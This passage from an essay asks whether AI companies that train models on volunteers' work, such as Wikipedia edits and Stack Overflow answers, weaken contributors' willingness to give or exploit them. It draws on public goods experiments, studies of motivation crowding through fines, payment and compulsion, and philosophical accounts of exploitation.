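This is good evidence that players learn from their earnings, but weaker evidence that they ignore each other. Players who saw the others' gifts reduced their own by 1.9 percentage points a round, compared with about 1 point among players who saw nothing. Burton-Chellew and Guérin treat the difference as negligible because it was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups played without information, too few to rule out a substantial effect. Also, 40% of the students said they had wanted equal outcomes or the best result for the group, so selfishness was far from universal.

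Burton-Chellew and West also looked for signs of learning in the published games. A player's own choice affects only part of their earnings, and generous partners can hide the cost of giving. If r is the return on each token and N the number of players, the share of the possible range of earnings that a player controls is

(1 − r) / ((1 − r) + r × (N − 1))

This comes to a third in the standard game, but only 12% in a group of twelve with the same return. People who learn from their earnings should therefore stop giving sooner in small groups and when returns are low, and across the 237 games they did. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's account does not include this effect, because in it the speed of decay depends on the kinds of people in the group.

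Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They trained their players more thoroughly and found that the players gave more to humans than to computers and divided into different types with each. By the researchers' own test, no more than 4% misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74% of the players in the second experiment still got the older question about the most profitable gift wrong. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that the study had no comparison group with ordinary instructions and that the trained players still gave a good deal to computers. Wang and colleagues think habits of fair behaviour may carry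 over into games with machines. In their *Reply to Strømland et al*, they argue that experimenters should minimise confusion and stop using it to explain cooperation.

Two other experiments support the economists' side. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (2023), Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher told players which choices would earn them the most, but this did not significantly change how much they gave. In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber compared the ordinary game with one in which players had very little information. They concluded that simple learning could not produce the pattern of decay that economists attribute to conditional cooperators.

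The dispute leaves the share of real conditional cooperators somewhere between 7% and about 60%. The upper figure is almost certainly too high, since it includes everyone who matched others by mistake. A share near 7% is also hard to believe, given Wang and colleagues' result and the many players who gave different amounts to humans and computers.

### Reciprocity among Wikipedia editors

Hour-long games with students give indirect evidence about people who have edited for ten years. For *Cooperation in a Peer Production Economy* (2013), Yann Algan, Yochai Benkler, Mayo Fuster Morell and Jérôme Hergueux had about 850 Wikipedia contributors play several games online for money, and compared each person's choices with their record of edits.

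Wikipedia contributors played three games. In the public goods game, they filled in a table showing how much they would give depending on what others gave. In the trust game, the first player sends money to the second, the experimenters multiply it, and the second decides how much to send back. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. Contributors who reciprocated more in the first two games had done more on Wikipedia, as had those who cared more about their image among other editors. Generosity in the dictator game, the closest of the three to a measure of altruism, did not predict how much people had edited.

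The confusion objection is weaker here. Some editors may have misunderstood the public goods game, but it is hard to see why misunderstanding it would be associated with years of work on an encyclopedia. The second player in the trust game also has little to misunderstand, because sending money back clearly leaves that player with less. The result could still have other explanations. Years of working with other editors may teach people to reciprocate, and editors who agree to take part in research may be more cooperative than the rest.

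Conditional cooperation can't be the whole explanation of how Wikipedia works, because contributions from a group of imperfect matchers should have dwindled long ago. Reeves and colleagues also found that the most active editors do a growing share of the work, which wouldn't happen if people closely matched everyone else's effort. Many of these editors presumably edit because they enjoy it, whereas nobody in the game enjoys giving up a token. Editors also choose to join, unlike students put into random groups, so people inclined to give nothing mostly never do.

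Premise 1 of the argument from reciprocity, that many contributors help on condition that others do their share, is therefore probably true in a modest form. A substantial minority of people, and perhaps a majority, adjust what they give to what others give. The Wikipedia editors who do so most tend to be among the more active, so their possible departure is more serious. But in all these experiments the others were fellow players, who could give to the project as well as benefit from it. An AI company is closer to an outsider who profits from the group's giving, and no player had to decide how to treat one. Editors who are conditional cooperators towards each other might take such a company into account when deciding how much to give, like the three matchers who counted the free rider, or might consider it no more relevant than the millions of readers who have never made an edit.

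## How compulsion, control and payment change willingness to help

Nobody makes the players give in the public goods game, but many volunteers help under someone who can pressure them, such as a school that requires service or a company that owns the website. Economists and psychologists have tested this pressure and sometimes found that it makes people who already had reasons to help do less. If AI companies' use of volunteers' work has the same effect, that would support premise 3, that people who feel used contribute less.

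### Coercion, control and incentives

Coercion means getting someone to help by threatening to leave them worse off if they refuse. A school that withholds diplomas from students who have done no community service coerces them, because few students can accept losing a diploma. Control means limiting or supervising how someone helps, for instance by setting a minimum or making decisions for them. An incentive is something a person gains by helping, or loses by not helping, that still leaves refusal a reasonable choice. A fine can be an incentive or coercion, depending on its size. A fine of a few dollars is an incentive for most parents, since they can easily afford it.

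Payment, fines and control can all cause motivation crowding, the weakening of a person's own reasons to help. This differs from the crowding out in Andreoni's tax experiment, where people gave less because the tax had already supplied part of what they wanted to give. In motivation crowding, as much help is needed as before, but the person cares less about giving it. Total help may still rise if a payment is large enough to outweigh the lost motivation.

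Researchers offer two main explanations. One is that the measure changes what the act means. Accepting two dollars turns the kindness of looking after a neighbour's child into a badly paid job. The other is that the measure signals distrust. A manager who sets a minimum shows that they expect some people to do less, and those who would have done more may take offence.

Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, describe a 1971 experiment in which the psychologist Edward Deci had college students play with a puzzle in three sessions. Deci paid one group for solving it in the second session only. In the third session, that group spent less time on the puzzle than students who were never paid. Later experiments found the same effect when people expected payment that depended on how well they did, but not when the payment was fixed or unexpected. Praise made people more interested in the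 task. Deci's students were playing for fun rather than helping anyone, so they are more like editors who enjoy the work than editors who want to do good.

### Fines at the day-care centres

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later these centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

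| Centres | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini give two explanations and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. The first is that parents may have feared that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as expelling the child, because the contract did not mention lateness. Parents learned from the fine that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after it ended. The second is that parents may have thought of the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy for less than the price of an hour's babysitting.

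The same researchers repeated the study with similar results in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), recording each family's lateness at ten centres over 18 weeks. Late arrivals rose with the fine and rose further after it ended, with the largest increase among families who had been late most often at the start. But small penalties do not always backfire. In *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024), players in a laboratory game could take money from another person. Charging them a fee beforehand reduced the amount they took, while a fine of the same value afterwards made no significant difference.

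Gneezy and Rustichini do not think all fines have this effect, and they expect that a very large one would have made parents punctual. The parents were also receiving help rather than giving it, so the study shows how a price can make people feel entitled to more of someone else's time, but it does not show whether the teachers became less willing to wait.

### Small payments

In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini paid 160 students 60 shekels each to turn up and answer 50 questions of the kind found in IQ tests. Some students also got money for each correct answer.

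| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In a second experiment, closer to volunteering, pairs of Israeli high-school students collected for charity door to door, with 30 pairs in each condition. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, compared with 154 for pairs offered a payment worth 1% of what they collected and 219 for pairs offered 10%.

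The evidence that small payments worsen performance is suggestive but not strong. In both experiments, with groups of this size, a gap as large as the one between no payment and the smallest payment would appear by chance nearly one time in ten. Much of the gap among the students came from people who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the smallest payment got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 who were unpaid. The remaining students averaged 30.7 correct answers with the smallest payment and 33.1 with none. According to a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, students on the same payment differed from each other much more than the payment groups did. But the ten best pairs of collectors paid 1% brought in 316 shekels, against 439 for the ten best unpaid pairs, so the payment did more than make the least interested give up.

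People also seem not to expect small payments to lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn a shekel for each correct answer by a partner, and let them choose whether to give the partner 0.1 shekels of it. Of the 53, 46 chose to pay, although the payment lowered both the partner's score and their own income.

Gneezy and Rustichini think that any mention of money leads people to treat the task as paid work and judge whether the pay is worth the effort. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) consider another possibility, that the person offering the money knows something about the task. People may then take the offer as a sign that the work is dull or difficult, or that they aren't very able.

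### A small model of payment and effort

The pattern is easy to reproduce with a few numbers. Suppose a volunteer values each hour of helping at 10, for their own reasons. The more hours they give, the more the time costs them, so that e hours cost e². Their satisfaction is

(own reasons + payment per hour) × e − e²

which is greatest when e is half of the sum in brackets. Without payment, the volunteer gives 5 hours. Now suppose that any payment at all reduces the volunteer's own reasons from 10 to 4, because the work has come to seem like a job.

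| Payment per hour | Own reasons per hour | Hours given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 |
| None, after a period of payment | 4 | 2 |

A payment of 2 lowers the hours given because it replaces only a third of the motivation it removes. A payment of 6 makes up the loss, so the organisation is paying for help it used to get for nothing. Only a payment above 6 increases the hours. The last row assumes that the volunteer's own reasons do not recover when the money stops, as the parents' punctuality did not recover in Haifa.

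People with no reasons of their own to help give no hours without payment and one hour for a payment of 2. The effect of a small payment on a community therefore depends on how many of its members already care. This example assumes that payment lowers the volunteer's own reasons from 10 to 4. If they stayed at 10, a payment of 2 would raise the hours from 5 to 6.

### Control as a sign of distrust

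The best-known experiment on distrust is by Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to pass to another player, the principal, who got two points for each one passed. The principal could first impose a minimum or leave the choice free. An agent who cared only about points would have passed on nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so the principal would always have earned more by imposing one.

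When the principal set a minimum, most agents passed on less than they would have if left alone. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. A low minimum could lose the principal money, since an agent who would have passed on 25 points might pass on only 5 when 5 was the minimum. A high minimum brought in enough from selfish agents to make up for the lost goodwill.

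Four 2012 replications by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found a weaker effect, and FORRT's register of replication studies records the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*. The replications largely confirmed that control reduces goodwill somewhat, but the loss was usually too small to make control a mistake. An organisation that sets rules for its volunteers can therefore expect to annoy some of them, but it won't necessarily end up with less work.

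### Required volunteering

Schools that require community service hope that students will acquire the habit. In *The Effects of "Mandatory Volunteerism" on Intentions to Volunteer*, Stukas, Snyder and Clary (1999) tested whether compulsion undermines it by following students who had to volunteer to graduate from college. People who have volunteered before usually intend to do so again, but Stukas and colleagues found no such link among students who felt strongly that others were controlling them.

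They then ran an experiment in which they required some students to serve and gave others a choice. Among students who had said they were unlikely to volunteer freely, those required to serve were less willing to volunteer in future than those given a choice. The requirement hardly affected students already inclined to volunteer.

This result does not fit well with the simplest version of motivation crowding, in which people with the strongest reasons of their own have the most motivation to lose. Keen students may not have felt pressured, because they would have done what was required anyway. Compulsion seems to put people off when it overrides their wishes, so it affects committed volunteers less than the phrase "weakening of a person's own reasons" suggests.

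Stukas and colleagues measured intentions, but a Maryland law let researchers study behaviour. In 1992 Maryland became the first American state to require service learning of all public high-school students, who must complete 75 hours. Helms (2013), in *Involuntary volunteering*, found that the rule increased volunteering among eighth-graders, who are about 13, but probably reduced it among older students. Helms told Education Week (2013) that students might see the work as "just homework for school". Some older students may also have stopped because they had already completed their hours, which would reflect a change in timing rather than a loss of motivation.

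Studies of universities and schools are harder to interpret because researchers did not decide who had to serve. *The impacts of mandatory service on students in service-learning classes* (Dienhart, Maruyama and colleagues, 2016) compared compulsory and optional courses at a large university in the American Midwest. Students in compulsory courses were less likely to want to do community work in future, but those in optional courses had chosen them and were probably keener from the start. Gallant, Smale and Arai asked university students about their high school service. Those who thought it was of high quality had a stronger sense of social responsibility, so bad placements may cause some of the harm that people blame on compulsion.

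### Paid and unpaid blood

Richard Titmuss, a British social policy scholar, did much to spread the idea that payment drives out generosity. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), he compared Britain, where donors gave blood without payment, with the United States, where many sold it. He argued that a market in blood discourages people who would have given it freely, and that it makes the supply less safe because sellers who need the money have a reason to hide illnesses. The comparison could not show that payment had these effects, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

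A Swedish experiment published by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson in 2008 partly supported Titmuss. An offer of 50 kronor (about $7) cut the share of women who agreed to become blood donors by almost half, but had no significant effect on men. When people could give the money to charity instead, the drop among women disappeared.

The World Health Organization and several national blood services have long opposed rewards for donors. In *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013), Lacetera, Macis and Slonim challenged this policy with a review of field studies from Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. These studies covered thousands or tens of thousands of people deciding whether to give blood, most of whom did not know they were being studied. The studies tested 19 rewards, ranging from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work. Eighteen of them increased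 donations, and more valuable rewards had larger effects.

Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* quotes the review's finding that none of the 15 rewards with safety data made the blood less safe. Donations also did not fall below their usual level after the rewards ended. This is the opposite of what happened in Haifa, and it counts against the idea that rewards do lasting damage to people's motivation to give.

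Macis explains in a World Bank blog post why earlier research had suggested the opposite. Some of it used small or unrepresentative samples, and much of it asked people what they would do if offered a reward. People are bad at predicting their own behaviour. A free cholesterol test, the one reward that had no effect, had been among the most popular in surveys.

Rewards may increase donations less across a country than at a single blood drive. The same three economists studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives and found that much of the increase came from donors who skipped a nearby drive that offered no reward, according to their summary, reproduced in Blattman's *Markets in bloody everything*. In Argentina, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found that only the more valuable rewards brought in extra donations (*The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*). Neither result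 shows that rewards drive donors away.

The field studies are better evidence than the surveys, but they don't quite test what Titmuss feared, which was a market where people sell their blood for cash. Most of the rewards in the field studies were small gifts, which organisers presented as thanks and usually gave to anyone who turned up, even if they couldn't donate. This removed the reason to lie about one's health. In the model above, a T-shirt seems to have left the donor's own reasons at 10, or perhaps raised them.

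### When crowding appears

Comparing the Haifa experiments with the blood trials suggests that a payment is more likely to backfire when it looks like a price, especially a low one. A collector offered 1% can work out how little they would earn for an evening's effort, while a donor given a free T-shirt has no such calculation to make. The Swedish result also fits this explanation, since women who could give the money away could still see themselves as donors rather than sellers.

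Crowding out also requires that people already have their own reasons to help. Macis describes a 1973 experiment in which an offer of payment made people who had never given blood more likely to give, and regular donors less likely. Macis distrusts this result because the researcher mentioned payment while recruiting participants, which may have affected who took part. If the result is right, payment helps recruit new volunteers but is risky with experienced ones, who do most of the work on Wikipedia.

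Control and compulsion do the most harm when people feel pressured or insulted by them. Volunteers who see the point of a rule, or who helped write it, have less reason to feel that way. Wikipedia's editors put up with a great many rules, most of which editors wrote. They might be much less willing to accept the same rules from a company.

### Communities that a company hosts or directs

In *Motivation, Governance, and the Viability of Hybrid Forms in Open Source Software Development* (2006), Sonali Shah studied how company control affects volunteers by comparing an ordinary open-source community with one in which a company let outsiders work on the code but kept more control over it. In both, most programmers joined because they needed the software to do something it did not yet do, and left once it did. A few stayed and came to treat the work as a hobby. They mattered most in the long run,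 because they took on jobs that nobody else wanted and kept the code simple enough for others to work on.

Shah found that two features of company control discouraged people from becoming hobbyists. The company had the final say over decisions, and its property rights limited what volunteers could do with the shared code. Someone who only wants to fix a bug may accept both, because they still get the fix, but someone who might have spent years on the project has more reason to care who decides its future and who owns the result.

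Shah compared only two communities, and programmers chose which to join, so other differences between the projects or their members may explain part of the result. Besides distrust, the result involves an objection to unequal exchange. The programmers who disliked the company's property rights objected to giving it code that it could use more freely than they could.

Like Shah's company-run community, Stack Overflow and Unsplash have owners who can change the rules without the volunteers' agreement, but their licences are more generous. Anyone may copy the answers on Stack Overflow, including the people who wrote them, so contributors are not locked out of their own work. A company's profit does not always put contributors off, either. In a comment on Coding Horror, the blog of Stack Overflow's co-founder Jeff Atwood, one of the site's early contributors described writing content so that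 the founders could make money. The commenter did not mind, and valued getting something "which you cannot buy with money".

### Forced giving and unwelcome use

Forcing someone to give is different from using their gift in a way they don't welcome. A person who is forced would have given less, or nothing, if free to choose. A teacher who makes students edit Wikipedia for a grade is forcing them to give. An editor who freely wrote an article in 2015 and later learns that a company trained a chatbot on it was not forced, but may object to how the article was used.

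Some cases lie in between. Suppose a site's owner announces that everything users post from now on will go to an AI company. Users are free to leave, but someone with ten years of reputation points would lose them. This is closer to control, and volunteers have protested against decisions platforms imposed on them. Most AI training, however, uses work that people had already published under a licence that let anyone copy it.

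The experiments on control offer little evidence about how editors respond to AI crawlers. Kosfeld and Falk's agents reacted to a principal who had judged them in advance, whereas a crawler that copies an article expresses no opinion about its author. Editors can still choose what to write, when, and whether to write at all. The studies of required service are also of limited relevance, because compulsion mainly put off students who had not wanted to volunteer, and Wikipedia's editors chose to do so.

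The idea that a measure can change the meaning of an act applies better to open knowledge communities. An editor who thought of each correction as a gift to readers may come to see it as unpaid work for a company, and may enjoy it less even without an offer of money or a quota. But in the experiments, the change in meaning came from an offer or demand made to the person helping, usually before they started. No participant learned afterwards that a stranger had profited. The payment studies apply more directly to AI companies that offer contributors money, since a small fee could do more harm than a gesture of thanks.

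The day-care study applies differently to AI companies, which are in the position of the parents. A company that copies Wikipedia for free may feel some obligation to name its source or limit its load on the servers. Once it pays for access, it may conclude, as the parents seem to have done, that it has bought the right to take as much as it likes.

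## When using volunteers' work counts as exploitation

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, which can happen with their consent and even to their benefit. An AI company might therefore exploit Wikipedia's editors even though nobody forced them to write and nothing has been removed from the encyclopedia. Philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair, so they reach different verdicts on AI companies. The argument from reciprocity depends more on whether volunteers feel exploited, and whether people give less or more when a stranger profits from their work.

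### Exploitation, coercion, theft, harm and free riding

Suppose a passer-by charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, and the hiker agrees because the water will save their life. Most philosophers would still call this exploitation because the terms are unfair, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001).

The hiker loses only by comparison with a sale at a fair price. The seller has not harmed the hiker in the ordinary sense, since the hiker is better off than if the two had never met. The seller has not coerced the hiker, who would be no worse off than before if the seller walked on, and has not stolen from the hiker, who agreed to pay.

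Most philosophers also think that an exploiter must gain something. A senior doctor who humiliates medical students abuses them but doesn't exploit them, while a hospital that makes its interns work long hours for low pay may well be exploiting them. A charity's crawler that overloads Wikipedia's servers harms the site, but it may not exploit the volunteers if the charity gains nothing from the copies.

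Exploitation is hardest to separate from free riding. The political philosopher Stuart White argues that when people take on burdens to produce something together, it is unfair to enjoy the result willingly without being willing to contribute a proportionate share. White was writing about people who might live on a state income without working. His requirement of a proportionate share may be one reason to treat readers and companies differently, since a schoolchild who looks up a date can contribute very little and an AI company can contribute a great deal. But White's principle concerns members of a cooperative scheme, whereas Wikipedia's editors deliberately write for outsiders.

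### Rival accounts of unfairness

The side that takes most of the gain from a deal is not necessarily exploiting the other. Suppose an employer earns $10 from an hour of someone's work, and the worker needs at least $2 an hour to survive. At a wage of $3, the employer gets $7 of the $8 they create between them, so if we judged by shares of the gain, the employer would be exploiting the worker. But if the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the gain from the sale, and by the same test would be exploiting the seller. For the same reason, showing that a chatbot's users gain more from it than the company does doesn't settle whether the company is exploiting anyone.

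Alan Wertheimer proposed a different test, in which a fair price is what buyers and sellers would agree on in a competitive market where neither side was desperate or uninformed. This test favors AI companies. Many people offer similar text for nothing, and another copy costs almost nothing to make, so the competitive price of one editor's articles would be close to zero. Editors could ask for more if they all bargained together, but they would then be acting as a monopoly, which the test excludes. However, even in a competitive market the buyer has to meet the seller's conditions, and Wikipedia's editors ask for credit.

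Matt Zwolinski and Hillel Steiner disagree about whether exploitation requires an earlier injustice. For Steiner, it happens when such an injustice lets one side gain more, and makes the other gain less, than they otherwise would. Zwolinski judges the terms of the exchange. If someone gets stranded in the desert through their own poor planning, a rescuer who demands everything they own exploits them, even though they have suffered no earlier injustice. A builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down exploits nobody, although the builder profits from a crime. Volunteers chose their licences freely, so on Steiner's view they have little to complain about unless a company broke the licence or committed some other injustice. On Zwolinski's view, they may have a complaint even if everything that led up to the AI training was fair.

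Benjamin Ferguson argues that, by most accounts of fairness, a great many ordinary deals are slightly unfair, often without anyone knowing which side has done better. For Ferguson, an exploiter must also believe that their gain wrongs the other side, or be negligent in not believing it. A company that trained a model on Wikipedia in 2019 could say it had never thought about whether this wronged the volunteers, but that excuse is much weaker after years of public complaints.

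The table applies these and three other accounts to a company that trains a model on volunteers' text and gives nothing back. The verdicts are inferences from each account.

| Account | Someone exploits another when | Verdict on the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer | the price is worse than in a fair, competitive market | Probably no exploitation, if it gives credit |
| Zwolinski | the terms of the deal are unfair | Depends on whether getting nothing is unfair |
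| Steiner | an earlier injustice improves their terms | None, unless it broke the licence or the law |
| John Roemer | the other group would do better, and theirs worse, if the other withdrew with its proper share of resources | Exploitation only if volunteers are worse off because of AI |
| Robert Goodin | they press an advantage over a person they should protect | Mainly where a maintainer is overworked or dependent |
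| Nicholas Vrousalis | they use power over another to enrich themselves | Unlikely, since editors take no orders from it |
| Ferguson | they gain unfairly, and believe or should believe that this wrongs the other | More likely now that volunteers have complained |

Except for Roemer's, these definitions mainly concern dealings between particular parties, so they are hard to apply to AI training, where no company profits noticeably from one person's edits. Other writers look for exploitation in the way a whole system works. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper about the tests developers use to compare AI models, defines it as a regular pattern in which some people carry burdens and risks and others collect the benefits. By this definition, the AI industry could exploit editors as a group even if no company had wronged any one of them. But the definition is so broad that it may also count readers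 as exploiters, because they regularly benefit from editors' work.

### The charge against AI companies

The argument that AI companies exploit volunteers has four steps: volunteers gave their work on certain understood terms; AI companies gain a great deal from it; the companies return little or break those terms; and they therefore take unfair advantage of the volunteers. Each step is open to a serious objection.

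The understanding is clearest in open-source software. Some developers choose share-alike (copyleft) licences because they believe software should stay open to everyone. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023), in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, argue that commercial use of these developers' code without credit "is not what they had in mind". Al-Kaswan and Izadi found that many popular code models had copyleft code in their training data. Only InCoder's creators had tried to leave it out, but they included Stack Overflow answers, whose licence requires credit.

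One objection is that the licences allow commercial use. Anyone who objects to profit can choose a licence that forbids it, and Wikipedia refuses text under such licences. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, answers that "that which is legal may still be unjust". Exploitation often involves consent, as the hiker's case shows, and most editors agreed to commercial reuse when it meant printed books and search engines. But a person who permits use for any purpose accepts that some purposes will be surprising. The objection therefore defeats the claim that profit alone breaks the understanding, but it does not excuse a company that leaves out the credit, which was always a condition of the permission. It is disputed whether the law requires credit after AI training, but an editor can fairly expect it either way.

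To show that the companies gain, Williams cites an estimate by Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel that paying people to produce the training text would cost more than everything else that goes into a major model. Williams concludes that the text is responsible for most of a model's value. This doesn't follow, because a company that had to pay for every sentence would buy far fewer of them. Much of the text also comes from newspapers, shops and people chatting, so volunteers deserve only part of the credit. Still, it is hard to argue that the companies gain little from text as reliable and plentiful as Wikipedia's.

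The companies' defenders can say that this gain takes nothing from volunteers, since copying an article doesn't use it up. That would be a good answer to a charge of theft, but the hiker was exploited without being harmed. Some philosophers still defend the non-worseness claim. They argue that if someone is entitled not to deal with another person at all, making a deal that both agree to and benefit from, and that hurts nobody else, can't be morally worse than making none. On this view, a company that ignored Wikipedia would have done no wrong, so a company that used it to build a helpful chatbot can't have done worse. Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. It may not apply to AI companies anyway, because chatbots take visitors away from the sites, and it is unclear whether a licence signed in 2010 amounts to agreement.

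Williams contrasts the trillions of dollars in revenue that AI companies hope for with the low billions that people whose work trained the models can currently expect to receive. Most of those billions come from the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over books, so volunteers get very little of the money.

Contributors do benefit from the chatbots. A programmer who answered questions on Stack Overflow for years may now save hours a week by using them. The usual reply is that exploitation can benefit both sides. A better reply is that the benefit isn't a return for contributing, since people who never answered a question get the same chatbot at the same price. But Wikipedia also treats contributors and non-contributors alike, and few editors think that unfair. A volunteer who is content with a return that everyone shares has some reason to accept a good free chatbot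 as that return, and less reason to accept one that requires a subscription.

Finally, many volunteers wanted to spread knowledge, and chatbots spread it, which could be a reason not to call the use of their work exploitation. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) answers this argument in the case of translators, whose past work trained machine translation. It accepts that AI benefits humanity but denies that this justifies leaving the people behind it unpaid and unseen. It also distinguishes open models, which anyone can download and use, from proprietary ones, which a company keeps to itself and charges for. A translator can reasonably regard work that went into an open model as a contribution to a shared resource. Noroozian et al. (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, add that many developers say they give back by making their models open, although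 the models often remain closed to outside scrutiny and give too little credit.

In the Common Voice project, volunteers record themselves speaking to create a public collection for training speech software. Companies may use the recordings freely and make money from them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the project as one of the clearest examples of a shared resource built for AI, and contrasts it with large collections that developers copied from the web. The volunteers know what their recordings are for, so it would be odd to say that a company exploits them by training on the recordings. This suggests that the charge of exploitation rests mainly on breaking volunteers' understanding of how their work will be used, and on how much the company keeps to itself, rather than on the profit.

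### Hard cases

A search engine copies all of Wikipedia and sells advertisements beside its results. Few editors have objected, because the search engine sends readers to the site and names it as the source. If the same company puts an AI summary above the link, it copies no more than before but sends fewer readers to the site, so a fair exchange can become unfair.

A printer who sells Wikipedia articles as books, but gives Wikipedia no money and sends it few readers, is free riding. This is not exploitation if the books meet the licence's conditions, because the printer keeps to the understanding with the editors and cannot charge much when anyone else may print the same book. A printer who hides that the text is free online takes unfair advantage of the buyers, and betrays the editors' trust by concealing where the text came from.

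A bank that runs its computers on free software may earn billions without contributing a line of code. The bank is a free rider, but developers who release free software knowingly allow anyone to run it for any purpose. But if the bank relies on one unpaid maintainer and demands urgent repairs from them, it uses up the maintainer's time and takes advantage of a sense of duty that most people would feel in that position. Goodin's account, which concerns people whom someone ought to protect, fits this case better than it fits the copying of code.

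OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar complaint. They forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and both have objected when rivals did so. A rival who trains on a chatbot's answers uses nothing up, and may make the chatbot's abilities more widely available. If that isn't enough to make the rival's conduct fair, it isn't enough to make the companies' use of volunteers' text fair either. The companies can reply that their customers accepted terms forbidding this, while volunteers invited everyone to reuse their work. That difference is real, but it depends on keeping to the terms, and volunteers also set terms for the reuse of their work.

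### A game with an outsider

None of this shows whether people give less when someone else profits from their gifts, but an extended version of the public goods game can test it. As before, four players have 20 tokens each, and every token given pays 0.4 to each of them. The extended version adds an outsider who cannot give and earns 1 for every token the players give.

Players who care only about money will still give nothing, and the outsider's profit makes no difference to them. It may matter to people who dislike unequal outcomes. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt described such people with a formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999):

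satisfaction = own earnings − α × (total by which others are ahead) / (n − 1) − β × (total by which others are behind) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of people in the comparison, including the player. The weight α measures how much the player minds being behind others, and β measures how much the player minds being ahead. Suppose both weights are 0.7, and the player knows that the other three will give everything.

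| | The player gives 20 | The player keeps 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Player's earnings | 32 | 44 |
| Earnings of each other player | 32 | 24 |
| Outsider's earnings | 80 | 60 |
| Satisfaction without the outsider | 32 | 44 − 14 = 30 |
| Satisfaction with the outsider | 32 − 8.4 = 23.6 | 44 − 10.5 − 2.8 = 30.7 |

Without an outsider, the player gives, because the discomfort of being 20 tokens ahead of three generous people outweighs the extra 12 tokens from keeping. With an outsider, the player keeps everything, because giving would leave them 48 tokens behind the outsider and keeping would leave them only 16 behind. The outsider also makes up a quarter of the comparison, so the other three players count for less and being ahead of them feels less bad.

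As with the three matchers who counted the free rider, the result depends on whom the player includes in the comparison. A player who ignores the outsider will give no matter how much the outsider earns.

Whether the player gives also depends on how much the outsider gains. If the outsider earned 0.4 per token, the same as each player, each of the five would end with 32 and the player would give. By the same arithmetic, the player would keep giving until the outsider earned about 0.48 per token. This fits the observation that people rarely object to readers who benefit about as much as they do.

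The model does not account for where the outsider's money comes from, which matters to the charge of exploitation. A player would also keep their tokens if the outsider had inherited the 80 and earned nothing from the gifts. The formula therefore describes dislike of being poorer than someone else rather than objection to being used. A β of 0.7 is also high, since the highest value in Fehr and Schmidt's own estimates is 0.6. In this game, a player needs a β above 0.6 to give even without an outsider.

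The model describes groups better than individuals. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) had the same people play four games, including a public goods game. Dislike of inequality predicted the average results fairly well, but it predicted less well how a particular person would behave from one game to the next.

### Experiments with outsiders

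Experimenters have tested several versions of this game with real outsiders. Engel and Rockenbach (2009), in *We Are Not Alone*, had groups play it in front of bystanders who gained from the gifts, lost from them or were unaffected. Players gave less whether bystanders gained or lost, provided the players risked ending up poorer than the bystanders. Even unaffected bystanders lowered giving somewhat. This is close to what Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts, and it suggests that players were reacting more to their own position than to a sense that bystanders were taking something from them.

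An earlier version of *We are not alone* put the result differently. Effects on bystanders made almost no difference to giving when players had no explicit rule about how much to give, but when players had agreed on a rule, both gains and losses to bystanders lowered giving. The authors thought bystanders' gains lowered giving because they increased the givers' risk of ending up worse off than others. Wikipedia has many explicit norms about good editing but none about how much anyone should edit, so it is unclear which result applies to it.

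People may also ignore harm to outsiders they never meet. In *Those Outsiders* (Delaney and Jacobson, 2013), players in groups of four could keep tokens worth two cents each or give them to a shared fund. Each token given paid every member one cent but cost each of two outsiders three cents, so it left the six people four cents worse off in total. Players gave 47% of their tokens when there were no outsiders, 25% when the outsiders came from other groups in the same room, and 43% when the outsiders were in a different room. The drop from 47% to 43% was small enough to be chance.

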